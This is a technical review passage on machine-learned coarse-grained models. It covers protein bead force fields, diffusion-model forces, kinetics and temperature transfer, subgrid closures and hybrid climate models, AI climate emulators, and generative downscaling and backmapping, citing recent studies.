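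The potential combines a neural network with a simple prior energy that keeps bonds and angles reasonable and stops beads from overlapping. With the prior alone, the four small test proteins stayed unfolded, so the network must have learned what makes them fold. The results are still sensitive to changes in the prior.

None of the test proteins had more than 40% sequence similarity to the training data. The model folded all four small proteins. The folded state was the most stable for three of them, but for the fourth, BBA, the model wrongly predicted that the unfolded state was more stable. The model also folded proteins of 54 and 73 residues from extended chains. A disordered peptide called PUMA formed a stable helix next to its natural partner, MCL-1, but not next to an unrelated protein, even though the training data contained no protein complexes. For mutations in the protein ubiquitin,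 the predicted changes in stability had a correlation of 0.63 with experiment and an average error of 1.25 kcal/mol.

The model produced overly compact structures for proteins that should be disordered. It is several orders of magnitude faster than atomistic simulation, but when two states are close in stability, its errors are large enough to make the wrong one appear more stable.

Charron and colleagues' 2025 model, which used a relatively simple network based on SchNet, stabilised folded Trp-cage. Park and colleagues also tried SchNet, but none of their versions stabilised it. The two studies used different beads and training data, so the training method isn't the only thing that determines whether a potential transfers.

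### Forces from a diffusion model

Diffusion models, best known for generating images, can also supply coarse forces. During training, random noise is gradually added to known bead arrangements, and a network learns the score at each noise level. To generate a new arrangement, the model starts from pure noise and uses the learned scores to remove it gradually. An energy-based diffusion model calculates the scores from an energy uₜ(R), where t is the noise level. At zero noise, kT × u₀ should equal W, so its slope can supply the forces for a coarse simulation. Training requires equilibrium arrangements, but not forces or repeated simulations.

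These models can generate accurate structures and still produce the wrong distribution when they drive a simulation. Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Energy Consistency Enables Reliable Coarse-Grained Molecular Dynamics from Diffusion Models*, explain why. Generation uses the scores at every noise level, while a simulation uses only u₀. Standard training constrains how the energy varies between arrangements at each noise level, but not directly how it changes from one level to the next. They prove that

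D(atomic data, u₀ model) ≤ E_space + E_time,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, E_space measures errors in the scores and E_time measures errors in how the energy changes with noise. Standard training reduces only E_space.

It is easiest to see why the extra term is needed when a system has two stable states. At low noise, a nearly empty gap separates the states, so the slopes within each state are little help in determining their relative populations. At high noise, the states overlap and the distribution is easy to learn. Tracking how the energy changes with noise links this distribution to the one at zero noise.

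Nie and colleagues therefore added a loss for E_time, which increased the time per training step by about half. They trained a separate model for each of four small proteins, with one bead per residue. In simulations, the average error in the free energies of the main states was below 1 kcal/mol for each protein. For Villin, the largest protein at 35 residues, the errors were less than a tenth of those from ScoreMD, an earlier correction method. ScoreMD's simulations of the three larger proteins also broke down 100 to 1,000 times sooner.

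Next, they trained a model on 550 eight-residue peptides and tested it on 20 others, where its free-energy errors were less than a fifth of ScoreMD's. The median computation needed to cover 80% of the important structures was about 1,700 times less than that needed for a microsecond of atomistic simulation. That figure excludes training, and a simulation can visit most structures without getting their proportions right. The study doesn't test transfer to unseen proteins or compare the method with mean force matching, so it doesn't show which method is better for a general protein model.

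### Right populations, wrong rates

Thermodynamic consistency does not determine how long a molecule takes to move from one state to another. At 300 K, the top of a barrier 5 kcal/mol high is about 0.02% as likely as the bottom of the neighbouring valley. Lowering the barrier to 4 kcal/mol raises this to about 0.12%. The populations of the stable states hardly change, but with the same friction the molecule crosses about five times as often. A model can therefore match almost every structure in the data but still get the rate badly wrong.

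Even an exact W would not give the correct rates, because it leaves out the friction and memory from the discarded atoms. Detecting wrong rates requires comparing quantities that involve time. Rescaling time corrects the rates if every process is too fast by the same factor, but not if, for example, folding is ten times too fast and diffusion three times.

Nateghi, Neureither and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Projection of Langevin Dynamics*, derive coarse equations of motion as well as a potential. For atoms that move with friction γ and random kicks, their equations for the coarse position z and velocity v are

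dz = v dt,
dv = [f(z,v) − γv] dt + √(2γkT D(z,v)) dB,

where f is an averaged force, D sets how strongly the random kicks dB act in each coarse state, and both can be estimated from atomistic data. The equations have the correct equilibrium distribution. They leave out memory, so their rates are accurate only if the coarse variables capture the slowest motions. In a two-dimensional test system, they reproduced both populations and transition times, but a protein would be a much harder test.

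For BBA, Nie and colleagues' model had a 0.135 probability of moving from one main state to another between frames, compared with 0.126 in the atomistic data and 0.183 for ScoreMD. This is good evidence that the model reproduces the pattern of transitions. Converting these probabilities into rates per second also requires matching the coarse model's time scale to real time.

### A potential fitted at one temperature

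W is a free energy, so it changes with temperature:

W(R) = U_W(R) − T S_W(R).

U_W is the average atomic energy for a given bead arrangement, and S_W is the entropy of the discarded detail. For bead arrangement B in the earlier example, U_W is 3 kcal/mol and S_W is k ln 100. Heating from 300 to 400 K lowers W for B from 0.25 to −0.66 kcal/mol, so B becomes more likely than A. A model fitted at 300 K would still use 0.25 kcal/mol at 400 K and predict that A occurs 58% of the time, but the correct figure is 30%.

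Venturin and Clementi (2026), in *Temperature transferable Machine Learned Coarse Grained model for proteins*, measured this failure on chignolin, a ten-residue protein. They trained one model on data from 320 K, one on data from 380 K, and a third, which takes temperature as an input, on data from both. The table shows how much each model favours the folded state, in kcal/mol. A negative number means the model favours the unfolded state.

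| Temperature | Atomistic | 320 K model | 380 K model | Temperature-dependent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 1.80 | 2.55 | 3.04 | 2.34 |
| 320 K | 1.59 | 2.49 | 2.78 | 2.13 |
| 350 K | 1.49 | 0.70 | 2.10 | 1.56 |
| 380 K | 1.41 | −0.63 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| 400 K | 1.02 | −1.52 | 0.07 | 0.27 |

The 320 K model favours the correct state at 320 K but the wrong one at 380 K. The 380 K model makes the folded state too stable at lower temperatures. The temperature-dependent model stays within 0.75 kcal/mol of the atomistic value throughout, although at 380 K it is no more accurate than the model trained only at that temperature. The atomistic values are uncertain by 0.24 to 0.77 kcal/mol, so small differences in the table mean little.

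In the temperature-dependent model, the network predicts W, and the entropy and energy are calculated from W and its temperature derivative as S_W = −∂W/∂T and U_W = W − T ∂W/∂T. The entropy and energy therefore remain consistent with each other at temperatures outside the training data. Training uses atomic energies as well as forces. All three models still describe the barrier between folded and unfolded states poorly, as is common with force matching.

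### Simulating with forces or generating structures

Someone who wants only the equilibrium structures does not need to run a simulation. Models such as BioEmu, trained on atomistic simulations and other data, generate each structure independently. Finding a state that makes up one structure in 1,000 still takes about 1,000 draws on average, but none of them requires simulating a molecule until it crosses an energy barrier. This is a strong argument for using such models to find which structures occur and how often, under conditions like those in the training data.

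Most of these generators, however, have no explicit energy, so if they produce a state too often, there is generally no way to reweight their output to the correct distribution. Boltzmann generators can be reweighted, but *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* puts their practical limit at a few thousand degrees of freedom. A generated set of structures also has no order in time. Similarly, *Protein Dynamics Beyond Structure Prediction* (Griffié, Shashkova and colleagues, 2026) notes that tools that predict one static structure do not give the folding pathway or its speed.

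Sampling structures from a coarse force field takes longer than drawing them from a generative model, but the force field has other uses. Researchers can add a bias, pull on a bead or place a second protein nearby, as Charron and colleagues did with PUMA, and simulate a possible path between states. The path's timing needs a separate check. Energy-based diffusion models reduce the need to choose between the two approaches, since one trained network can generate structures and supply forces for simulation. Comparing the distributions of generated and simulated structures is a useful test, because if they differ, at least one is wrong.

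## Supplying the effect of unresolved scales in fluid and climate models

Fluid and climate modellers usually know the fine-scale equations but lack the computing power to solve them on a fine enough grid. If they average the equations over larger grid cells, they lose part of the effect of the small scales and have to supply it in the coarse model some other way.

### The gap that averaging leaves

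Suppose a coarse cell covers two fine cells in which a fluid moves at speeds of 1 and 3. The momentum carried by the flow depends on the square of the speed. The mean of the squares is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, but the mean speed is 2, and its square is 4. A coarse model that stores only the mean speed would therefore underestimate the mean square by 1.

The same gap appears in the equations. In one dimension, a simplified equation for a fluid's velocity u is

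∂u/∂t + ∂(u²)/∂x = ν ∂²u/∂x²,

where ν is the viscosity. Let ⟨u⟩ be the average of u over a fixed width Δ, an operation known as filtering. We can average and differentiate in either order, so

∂⟨u⟩/∂t + ∂⟨u²⟩/∂x = ν ∂²⟨u⟩/∂x².

The coarse model has no value for ⟨u²⟩. If we write ⟨u²⟩ = ⟨u⟩² + τ, the equation becomes

∂⟨u⟩/∂t + ∂⟨u⟩²/∂x = ν ∂²⟨u⟩/∂x² − ∂τ/∂x.

Every term except the last depends only on the coarse velocity. The last term is the subgrid term, in which τ = ⟨u²⟩ − ⟨u⟩² is the subgrid stress. In the two-cell example, τ is 1. In three dimensions, the stress is τᵢⱼ = ⟨uᵢuⱼ⟩ − ⟨uᵢ⟩⟨uⱼ⟩.

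If the fluid in both fine cells moves at speed 2, the mean is the same as before, but τ is 0. The coarse velocity in a cell therefore doesn't determine τ, and the coarse description isn't closed. A rule that estimates τ from coarse variables is called a closure. Joseph Smagorinsky's 1963 closure, still a standard baseline, treats the unresolved eddies as extra viscosity equal to (CΔ)² times the local rate of strain, where C is a constant. Climate modellers call such rules parameterizations and also use them for clouds and other processes smaller than a grid cell.

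### Deriving the missing rule

For some materials, mathematicians can derive the coarse rule exactly. One example is a wall made of many thin layers of equal thickness, with heat conductivities that alternate between 1 and 4. Heat flowing steadily across the wall has the same flux in every layer, so the temperature gradient must be four times as steep in the less conductive layers. If the average gradient is 1, the two gradients are 1.6 and 0.4, and the flux is 1 × 1.6 = 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, so the wall behaves like a uniform material with a conductivity of 1.6.

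The ordinary average, here 2.5, is right only along the layers, as with the stiffness of the layered block. It overestimates the flux across the layers by 56%.

Homogenization generalises this calculation. It solves the fine equation for one repeating unit under a given average gradient and uses the resulting flux in the coarse equation. The unit must be much smaller than the distance over which the average temperature changes. Turbulence has no such gap in scale, because its eddies come in a continuous range of sizes on both sides of the grid spacing.

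### Running small fine simulations as needed

If nobody can derive the rule in advance, a program can compute it during the simulation. The heterogeneous multiscale method, which Weinan E and Bjorn Engquist introduced in 2003, starts from a coarse equation that is complete except for one quantity, such as a flux. Wherever the coarse solver needs the flux, the program sets up a small fine simulation that matches the local coarse state, runs it until the flux settles, and returns the average. For the layered wall, each small simulation needs only one pair of layers. If the wall has 5,000 pairs and the coarse grid has 20 points, the program simulates 20 pairs instead of 5,000.

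Equation-free computation, which Yannis Kevrekidis and colleagues developed at about the same time, doesn't require knowing even the form of the coarse equation. The program builds a fine state with the desired coarse values, simulates it for a short burst, and extrapolates. Suppose a coarse variable is 50.0 after 8 milliseconds and 49.8 after 10. It is falling by 0.1 per millisecond, so the program jumps 90 milliseconds ahead to 40.8, builds a new fine state with that value, and repeats. Only 10 of every 100 milliseconds need detailed simulation. The program ignores the start of each burst because the newly built fine state is artificial. If the fine detail takes longer than the burst to settle, the estimated rate of change will be wrong.

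Climate modellers use a similar method called superparameterization. *Crowdsourcing the Frontier* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with 384 global grid columns, each about 1,300 kilometres wide. Every column contains a small cloud model, a vertical slice 128 kilometres long with a grid spacing of 2 kilometres. This approach improves the simulation of extreme rainfall and the rhythm of El Niño. But it imposes an artificial gap between the scales, which introduces errors, and it needs too much computation for long climate projections. However, each cloud model passes its average effect to the global model at every step, and a neural network can learn to predict that effect from the coarse state.

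### Making training data from fine simulations

To learn a subgrid term, researchers run a fine simulation, average it onto the coarse grid, and record the coarse state and the missing effect in each coarse cell. For example, if each coarse cell covers two fine cells, fine speeds of 1, 3, 2 and 2 give two training pairs. Both have a coarse speed of 2, but τ is 1 in the first and 0 in the second.

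Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, did this for cloud microphysics, the processes that form and remove droplets, ice, rain and snow. They ran the global atmosphere model ICON on a 5-kilometre grid for 22 days, discarded the first 10 days, and averaged the rest onto an 80-kilometre grid. For each grid cell, their network uses the pressure, temperature and amounts of six forms of water to predict how fast the temperature and the six amounts change.

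The choice of filter affects the result. A coarse solver's own numerical errors also smooth the flow, so its effective filter may differ from the one that produced the training data. *Neural network-based closure models for large-eddy simulations with explicit filtering* (2024) calls this mismatch dataset shift, meaning the network receives different inputs in use than in training.

### Training on stored data or through the solver

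The simplest approach is to fit the network to stored pairs, without running the coarse model. Fluid researchers call this a priori training, and climate researchers call it offline training. The alternative is to run the coarse solver for many steps with the network inside it, compare the result with the averaged fine simulation, and adjust the network to reduce the difference. This usually requires a differentiable solver, which lets a program calculate how each network weight affects the final flow.

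*DPM* (2019) explains why the two approaches give different results. A network trained on stored data receives only correct coarse states during training, but in use it receives states that contain errors from the solver and from its own earlier predictions. *Embedded training of neural-network sub-grid-scale turbulence models* (2021) describes a network fitted to the stored subgrid stress of a turbulent jet. Training took only 5.5 hours on 24 GPU nodes, but the resulting simulation got even the mean velocity wrong.

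*Differentiable Turbulence* (2023) compares training through the solver with training on stored data, using the same network architecture for both. The network trained through the solver matched the fine simulation's statistics almost perfectly, while the one trained on stored data deviated visibly. In *Solver-in-the-loop approach to closure of shell models of turbulence*, Freitas, Um and colleagues (2024) also trained through the solver, using a simplified model of turbulence. Their closure reproduced high-order statistics, which are sensitive to rare, large fluctuations.

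Training through the solver takes more computation and memory. According to *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (2025), the memory needed to calculate gradients in one hybrid climate model grows rapidly with the number of time steps. Most established solvers would also need major changes to become differentiable. Suriyanarayanan and Chakraborty (*Deep Learning of Solver-Aware Turbulence Closures from Nudged LES Dynamics*, 2026) avoid training through the solver by nudging the coarse simulation towards the fine data and learning a correction that tracks the coarse solver's errors.

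A network trained through one solver can also become tied to it, because it learns to compensate for that solver's errors. *Generalizable turbulence closures across bluff-body shapes by PINN-based solver-agnostic training* (2026) instead proposes penalising violations of the averaged flow equations during training. The resulting closure worked in an independent solver, whereas one trained only to fit the stored stress did not.

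### Why an accurate term can make the model fail

An example shows how a good fit can produce an unstable model. Let z be the size of a disturbance in the coarse flow. At each step, the resolved motion multiplies it by 1.08, and the true subgrid effect removes 0.10z, so the disturbance shrinks to 0.98z. Suppose a network learns to remove only 0.07z. Its R² for the subgrid effect is 0.91, but the disturbance now grows by 1% per step, or about 21,000-fold in 1,000 steps. A network that removes 0.14z has a lower R², 0.84, but the model is stable.

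Much smaller errors can also cause drift. With 20-minute time steps, a heating error of 0.001 K per step would add up to 26 K in a year if nothing opposed it. Accumulated errors can also push the model into states missing from the training data, where the network's predictions may be far worse.

Sarauer and colleagues measured both the fit and the survival time of their cloud networks. The table shows five of the configurations.

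| Training samples | Network parameters | R² on stored data | Stable simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 340,248 | 0.674 | 5 days |
| 5 million | 340,248 | 0.722 | 1.3 years |
| 20 million | 340,248 | 0.742 | At least 10 years |
| 20 million | 6,712 | 0.681 | 2 months |
| 20 million | 87,504 | 0.713 | 2 years |

Networks with a better fit generally produced longer simulations, but R² predicted the length poorly. Two networks whose R² differed by 0.07 produced simulations lasting five days and at least ten years, and the simulation using the network with an R² of 0.713 lasted longer than the one using the network with 0.722.

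The random starting point of a network's training can also affect whether the climate model keeps running. Lin and colleagues trained 90 networks to replace the small cloud models, combining six architectures with five training set-ups and three random starting points. The starting point hardly affected the fit to stored data, but in some cases one network crashed the climate model in its fourth or fifth year, while the model kept running with others of the same design.

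### Conservation, randomness and memory

A closure can conserve some quantities by construction. The filtered equation contains only the derivative of τ, so any momentum that the subgrid term removes from one cell enters its neighbour. A network that predicts τ therefore keeps the total momentum correct even when τ is wrong, whereas one that predicts the whole subgrid term directly is not guaranteed to.

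Other physical rules need explicit corrections. In Sarauer and colleagues' simulations, small negative amounts of water crashed the model within days. Setting them to zero allowed simulations of several years, and limiting predictions to the range in the training data extended this to ten years. These corrections typically affected fewer than 0.1% of grid points at a time. But forcing every cell to conserve water exactly produced clouds at the wrong heights. Rain and snow fall out of a cell, and the conventional scheme conserves water over the whole column. Modellers therefore have to impose a conservation law at the scale where it holds.

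One coarse state can have several subgrid effects, and a stochastic closure represents this by choosing among them at random. The two training pairs with a coarse speed of 2 have τ values of 0 and 1. A network that minimises squared error will predict 0.5, which is wrong for both, while a stochastic closure would draw 0 or 1 with equal probability. *Reduced Data-Driven Turbulence Closure for Capturing Long-Term Statistics* (2024) notes that researchers often fit such random processes to a fine reference simulation.

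Past coarse states carry information about the discarded detail, as the Mori–Zwanzig equation shows, so memory can narrow down the possible effects of that detail. Lin and colleagues gave their networks the rates of change from the two previous steps, along with large-scale forcings and latitude. Every architecture then fitted the stored data better, but the effect on coupled simulations varied. One convolutional network that had drifted badly without these inputs now had the lowest temperature errors, while the architecture with the best fit to stored data crashed within ten simulated days. The experiment added several inputs at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of memory. A plausible explanation for the crashes is that past rates of change feed a network's own errors back into it.

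### Hybrid climate models

A hybrid climate model solves known equations for the large-scale flow and learns some or all of the remaining processes. Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues introduced the best-known example, NeuralGCM, in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023; final version 2024). Its differentiable solver moves air, heat and moisture, and a neural network uses the state of each vertical column of air to supply the effects of clouds, rain, radiation and small-scale motion. The researchers trained the two together on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations, gradually lengthening the training forecasts from 6 hours to as many as 5 days.

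With observed sea temperatures as input, 22 of 37 simulations on a 2.8-degree grid remained stable for 40 years. All 22 reproduced the global warming trend in ERA5, but the 40-year results leave out the 15 simulations that failed. On a 1.4-degree grid, 35 of 37 simulations completed two years, and one produced 83 tropical cyclones in a year for which ERA5 has 86. A stochastic version also made more accurate ensemble weather forecasts than the leading physics-based system for almost all variables and forecast lengths. *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* (2024) describes a later version that was much more stable, although the researchers still trained several networks and kept the most stable one.

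Newer hybrid models remain stable on harder problems, but they do not consistently simulate the climate more accurately. Most of Lin and colleagues' simulations ran for four or five years with full cloud microphysics. All six architectures made similar errors, including too little water vapour in the tropics, which suggests that changing the architecture alone will not remove them. The study used a very coarse grid and repeated the same annual cycle of sea temperatures, so it is an easier test than a realistic projection.

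*Beyond the Training Data* (2025) describes a convection network trained on data from one climate model and transferred to another. The network also predicts its own error, and the simulation relies more on a conventional scheme when the predicted error is large. Several versions improved rainfall statistics. Simulations using networks trained with noise added to their inputs ran for at least 20 years, both with and without the conventional scheme.

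Sarauer and colleagues' ten-year simulations matched observations about as well as simulations with conventional microphysics and needed two fewer adjustable parameters, but they did not reduce the model's long-term biases. After tuning, both versions had an error score of 0.14 in January, but in July the network version scored 0.47 and the conventional version 0.21. The training data covered only 12 days of northern winter, which may explain the network version's larger error in July.

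Researchers disagree about whether short weather forecasts are the right training target for a climate model. Kochkov and colleagues consider NeuralGCM strong evidence that they can be, but acknowledge that processes such as cloud feedbacks may affect a few days' weather too little to be learned this way. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative from the Climate Modeling Alliance (CliMA). The method adjusts learned components until the model's long-term statistics match observations, using ensembles of simulations instead of gradients. This targets climate directly, but errors can cancel in the averages, so the modellers also use weather forecasts several weeks ahead to find specific faults.

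### Emulators without a subgrid term

A weather or climate emulator learns the whole coarse rule F instead of adding a learned term to known equations. This learned rule includes the effects of clouds and turbulence, so modellers don't have to define τ. ACE2, an atmosphere emulator from the Allen Institute for AI, uses a neural operator, a network designed to work on continuous fields. It represents the atmosphere in eight layers with a grid spacing of about 100 kilometres, and predicts its state six hours ahead.

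Beucler and colleagues report that ACE2 runs about 130 times faster than the physics-based model it imitates, at a similar resolution, and uses about 700 times less energy per simulated year. They attribute much of emulators' speed to the fact that they can track fewer variables and layers and take longer time steps. Their comparison excludes the computation needed to produce the training data and train the emulator.

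Emulators have to stay stable when their predictions become their next inputs. The version of ACE2 with the smallest short-range error does not necessarily simulate the climate most accurately, so ACE2's developers test candidate versions in simulations that span several years.

*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI models, including two versions of NeuralGCM. The models were trained on ERA5 and given observed sea temperatures and sea ice, but not carbon dioxide concentrations. Most had smaller average errors than GFDL-CM4, a conventional climate model, although GFDL-CM4 had not been fitted to ERA5. The comparison also included simulations with sea temperatures raised everywhere by 2 or 4 K.

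| Model | Known flow equations | Warming in 2015–2024 | Response to warmer seas |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM | Yes | Captured well | Land warms more than ocean |
| DLESyM | No | Captured well | Land warms more than ocean |
| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | No | Captured well | General warming, no extra over land |
| ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3 and MD-1.5 | No | Underestimated | Ocean warms too little, land cools |

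NeuralGCM and DLESyM gave the most plausible responses because they came closest to the extra warming over land that physics-based models predict. NeuralGCM's result supports keeping the known equations, but DLESyM did about as well without them. DLESyM may have benefited from training data that included 18 months of the test period. It may also have benefited from filling in sea temperatures over land, since its inputs there also rose by up to 4 K. Keeping the known equations doesn't guarantee a plausible response, since the original NeuralGCM responded plausibly to seas 1 or 2 K warmer but not to seas 4 K warmer.

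### Separating warm seas from carbon dioxide

Historical data make it hard to learn what causes warming, because sea temperatures and carbon dioxide have risen together. Henn and colleagues withheld carbon dioxide as an input partly because a network can use its steady rise to infer the date. According to *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026), ACE2 models that receive carbon dioxide seem to rely on its rise more than on sea temperature. Results on unfamiliar climates improved when input variables were masked during training and global averages were removed.

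*Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the problem by running an earlier version of ACE2 with observed sea temperatures and carbon dioxide held at its 1979 level. Near-surface air warmed by only about 0.3 K from 1980 to 2020, much less than in SHiELD, the physics-based model that ACE2 was imitating.

To separate the effects of sea temperature and carbon dioxide, researchers ran nine five-year SHiELD simulations in which sea temperatures rose by 1 K per year while carbon dioxide jumped to a new random level every 30 days. They then trained an emulator on a mixture of these and more conventional simulations. When they raised sea temperatures by 4 K without changing carbon dioxide, the new emulator's warming pattern differed from SHiELD's by only 0.22 K (root mean square). It used 90 years of training data, compared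 with 120 and about 132 for two earlier versions.

The varied training data helped more than enforcing energy conservation. When carbon dioxide suddenly quadrupled, an earlier emulator reached its final, warmer climate in about 90 days, although the ocean had barely begun to warm. Forcing a later version to conserve energy slowed this response, but not enough. Adding the varied simulations to the training data corrected it, and enforcing energy conservation then made little difference. The earlier emulator did have a rule that balanced the global water budget. Because its air gained moisture too quickly, this rule cut rainfall by nearly 1 millimetre per day, about ten times the drop in SHiELD.

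The sea surface in the training data warmed by up to 5 K, so the 4 K test gave the emulator a new combination of conditions but not a hotter ocean than it had seen. The emulator also inherits SHiELD's errors, and physics-based models differ in how strongly their climate responds to carbon dioxide. It also may not stay stable over long simulations. Of four 1,000-year simulations, each with a different constant climate, three remained stable. In the fourth, conditions in the stratosphere shifted abruptly in year 506, and the air near the surface then warmed by 1.6 K in about eight years.

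## Filling in fine detail and making parts add up to wholes

A climate model may give the average rainfall over an area 100 kilometres wide, while someone planning flood defences needs the rainfall in one valley. A chemist who has simulated a protein as beads may need the positions of its atoms to study how they interact. Climate scientists call this step from coarse to fine detail "downscaling", and chemists call it "backmapping".

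### Many fine states fit one coarse state

A coarse state z doesn't determine the fine state, only how likely each fine state is. For every fine state x with C(x) = z,

p(x|z) = p(x) / P(z),

and all other fine states have probability zero. A thermodynamically consistent coarse model produces each z with probability P(z), so adding detail drawn from p(x|z) would give every fine state its correct probability.

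Suppose two neighbouring cells each get either 0 or 20 mm of rain, independently and with equal probability, and we know only that their mean is 10 mm. Then one cell got all the rain, and it is equally likely to be either one. As with the subgrid term, a network trained to minimise squared error will predict the average of the two cases, 10 mm in each cell, which never happens. Debeire, Paçal and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Constrained Adaptive Flow Matching for Climate Downscaling*, give this as the reason such networks produce overly smooth maps and underestimate extremes. Generative models avoid the problem by drawing a different sample each time.

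### Two separate tests

A good generator G has to pass the round-trip test, C(G(z)) = z, but its samples should also vary as much as real fine states with the same z. Predicting 10 mm in both cells passes the test but gives no variety. Drawing each cell's value separately gives the right variety within each cell, but half the samples fail the test because their mean is 0 or 20 mm instead of 10 mm.

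Spread is harder to test because there is usually only one true fine state for each coarse state, so researchers pool many cases. If they draw ten samples per case and rank the true value among them, the true value should be equally likely to take any of the 11 positions. A chart of these positions, the rank histogram, is U-shaped if the samples are too alike, because the true value then often falls outside their range. The spread-skill ratio, which is the standard deviation of the samples divided by the typical error of their average, should be about 1. A lower value means the samples are too alike.

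### Enforcing the round trip

Suppose a generator gives 6, 8, 12 and 18 mm of rain in four cells whose mean must be 10 mm. Their mean is 11. Subtracting 1 from each gives 5, 7, 11 and 17, and multiplying each by 10/11 gives about 5.5, 7.3, 10.9 and 16.4. Both corrections give the required mean, but subtracting 1 would turn a dry cell into −1 mm, while scaling keeps dry cells dry and never makes rainfall negative.

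When a neural network outputs negative rainfall, the order of the corrections matters. If the first cell were −2 instead of 6, the mean would be 9. Adding 1 to every cell and then replacing negative values with zero gives 0, 9, 13 and 19, whose mean is 10.25. Replacing negative values first and then scaling gives 0, 8.4, 12.6 and 18.9, which has the correct mean of 10.

*Towards Physics-Constrained Rectified Flow for Climate Downscaling* (Sharma, 2026) applies this second correction to finished samples, using one scaling factor for the whole region. This guarantees the regional total but not the total for any single river basin. The check is worth running because accuracy scores can miss impossible values. In this study, an uncorrected diffusion model had better accuracy scores than the corrected models on one year of data, but 45% of the rainfall values in its average prediction were negative.

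A constraint layer makes the correction inside the network, as its last step, so training takes the correction into account. Harder, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Hard-Constrained Deep Learning for Climate Downscaling*, compared several such layers. One of them, the softmax layer, calculates

yⱼ = x exp(ỹⱼ) / (average of exp(ỹ) over the cells),

where x is the coarse value, ỹⱼ is the network's raw output for cell j, and yⱼ is the corrected value. Exponentials are positive, so the result can't be negative, although it also can't be exactly zero unless x is.

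The third option is a penalty, which adds the mismatch with the coarse value to the training loss. It encourages agreement but doesn't guarantee it. The table shows results for sharpening maps of atmospheric water content by a factor of four.

| Method | Typical error | Mismatch with coarse input |
|---|---|---|
| Simple interpolation | 0.800 | 0.169 |
| Network without constraint | 0.657 | 0.058 |
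| Network with penalty | 0.801 | 0.023 |
| Layer that adds a constant | 0.580 | 0 |
| Layer that scales | 0.606 | 0 |
| Softmax layer | 0.582 | 0 |

The constraint layers improved accuracy as well as agreement with the coarse maps, probably because those maps were exact averages of the fine ones, so the constraint supplied true information. With the penalty, the network was no more accurate than interpolation. Harder and colleagues found that changing the penalty's weight improved either accuracy or agreement, but rarely both.

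Penalties can work better if training handles this conflict. Debeire and colleagues penalised mismatches in rainfall and humidity in every coarse cell, and adjusted each training step so that it didn't work against either goal. Their model sharpens maps from 63 to 6.3 kilometres. The penalty reduced the mismatch by 41% in Central Europe, where they trained the model, and by up to 52% in two regions outside the training data, where it also halved the model's tendency to predict too much rain. They didn't test the model on a future climate. In Sharma's smaller study, penalties made no measurable difference to accuracy when the samples were also corrected afterwards.

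Correcting finished samples can distort their distribution. In the two-cell example, a generator that ignores the mean produces 20 mm in both cells a quarter of the time. Scaling turns this into 10 mm in both, which has the right mean but never occurs. *Predict-Project-Renoise* (Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe, 2026) instead corrects samples while a diffusion model is still generating them. At each noise level, the method predicts the clean state, corrects it to satisfy the constraint, adds noise again, and repeats. The added noise lets the sample move towards states that are both allowed and realistic. In tests that included a global weather model with about 100 million variables, the method kept violations low and the distribution accurate.

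*Physics-constrained generative machine learning-based high-resolution downscaling of Greenland's surface mass balance* (2025) describes corrections during generation that let a trained model handle inputs far outside its training data. At the intermediate steps, the method takes the difference between each coarse block's value and the average of its fine cells, and adds it back to those cells. It makes no correction at the last step, so the final fine cells may not average exactly to the coarse value.

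### How well generative downscaling works

*An intercomparison of generative machine learning methods for downscaling precipitation* (Rampal, Ward-Leikis et al., 2025) compared seven generative models of daily rainfall over New Zealand. The models turned weather maps with cells about 130 kilometres wide into rainfall maps with 12-kilometre cells. Two were generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network is trained to produce outputs that a second network can't distinguish from real data. The others used diffusion or flow matching, related methods that gradually transform noise into data.

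Four of the five diffusion and flow-matching models had almost flat rank histograms. One of the GANs produced nearly identical samples, but it was among the best at predicting how much the wettest day of the year would change by the end of the century, with an average bias of zero. One flow-matching model had a bias of −1.7 percentage points, and the other five generative models underestimated the change by 5 to 7 points. A model can therefore have the right spread on individual days and still get the effect of climate change wrong, or the reverse.

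The training period also matters. *CORDEX-ML-Bench* (Rampal, González-Abad and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 downscaling set-ups in the European Alps, New Zealand and Southern Africa. Models trained only on 1961–1980 consistently underestimated future changes, while those also trained on simulations of 2080–2099 did much better. Generative models were clearly better than deterministic ones for rainfall, but their advantage was smaller for maximum temperature.

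Many generative models still produce samples that are too alike. *High-Resolution Climate Projections Using Diffusion-Based Downscaling of a Lightweight Climate Emulator* (2026) reports this for both of its diffusion models, even though they added realistic detail. For wind, *Generative Unsupervised Downscaling of Climate Models via Domain Alignment* (2026) describes the simple remedy of using more noise when generating samples. A moderate increase made the rank histogram almost flat, but a larger one made the samples too varied and less physically plausible.

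The number of generation steps can also affect spread. In the New Zealand study, a better numerical solver gave one flow-matching model the right spread in 25 steps, while a simpler solver needed more than 100. A wrong spread may therefore come from the solver rather than from what the network learned.

In a weather forecast, the coarse state is uncertain too. *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2026) reports that applying a diffusion model to an ensemble of coarse forecasts increased their spread, because the model added uncertainty about the detail to uncertainty about the large-scale weather. Most of the models tested in the paper were still overconfident. For one of the two storms, a physics-based regional model had the best spread-skill ratios, 0.98 for forecasts one week ahead and 1.04 for three weeks ahead.

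### Rebuilding atoms from beads

The same two tests apply to backmapping methods. *An Iterative Framework for Generative Backmapping of Coarse Grained Proteins* (2025) proposes adding the atoms in two stages for very coarse models, because one-step methods have trouble with these. *PHASE* (2026) describes a protein model in which the coarse state assigns each residue to a cluster. When the researchers rebuilt the atoms and assigned the clusters again, about 22% of the assignments in structured regions had changed. A user who needs a particular coarse state would therefore have to check each rebuilt structure.

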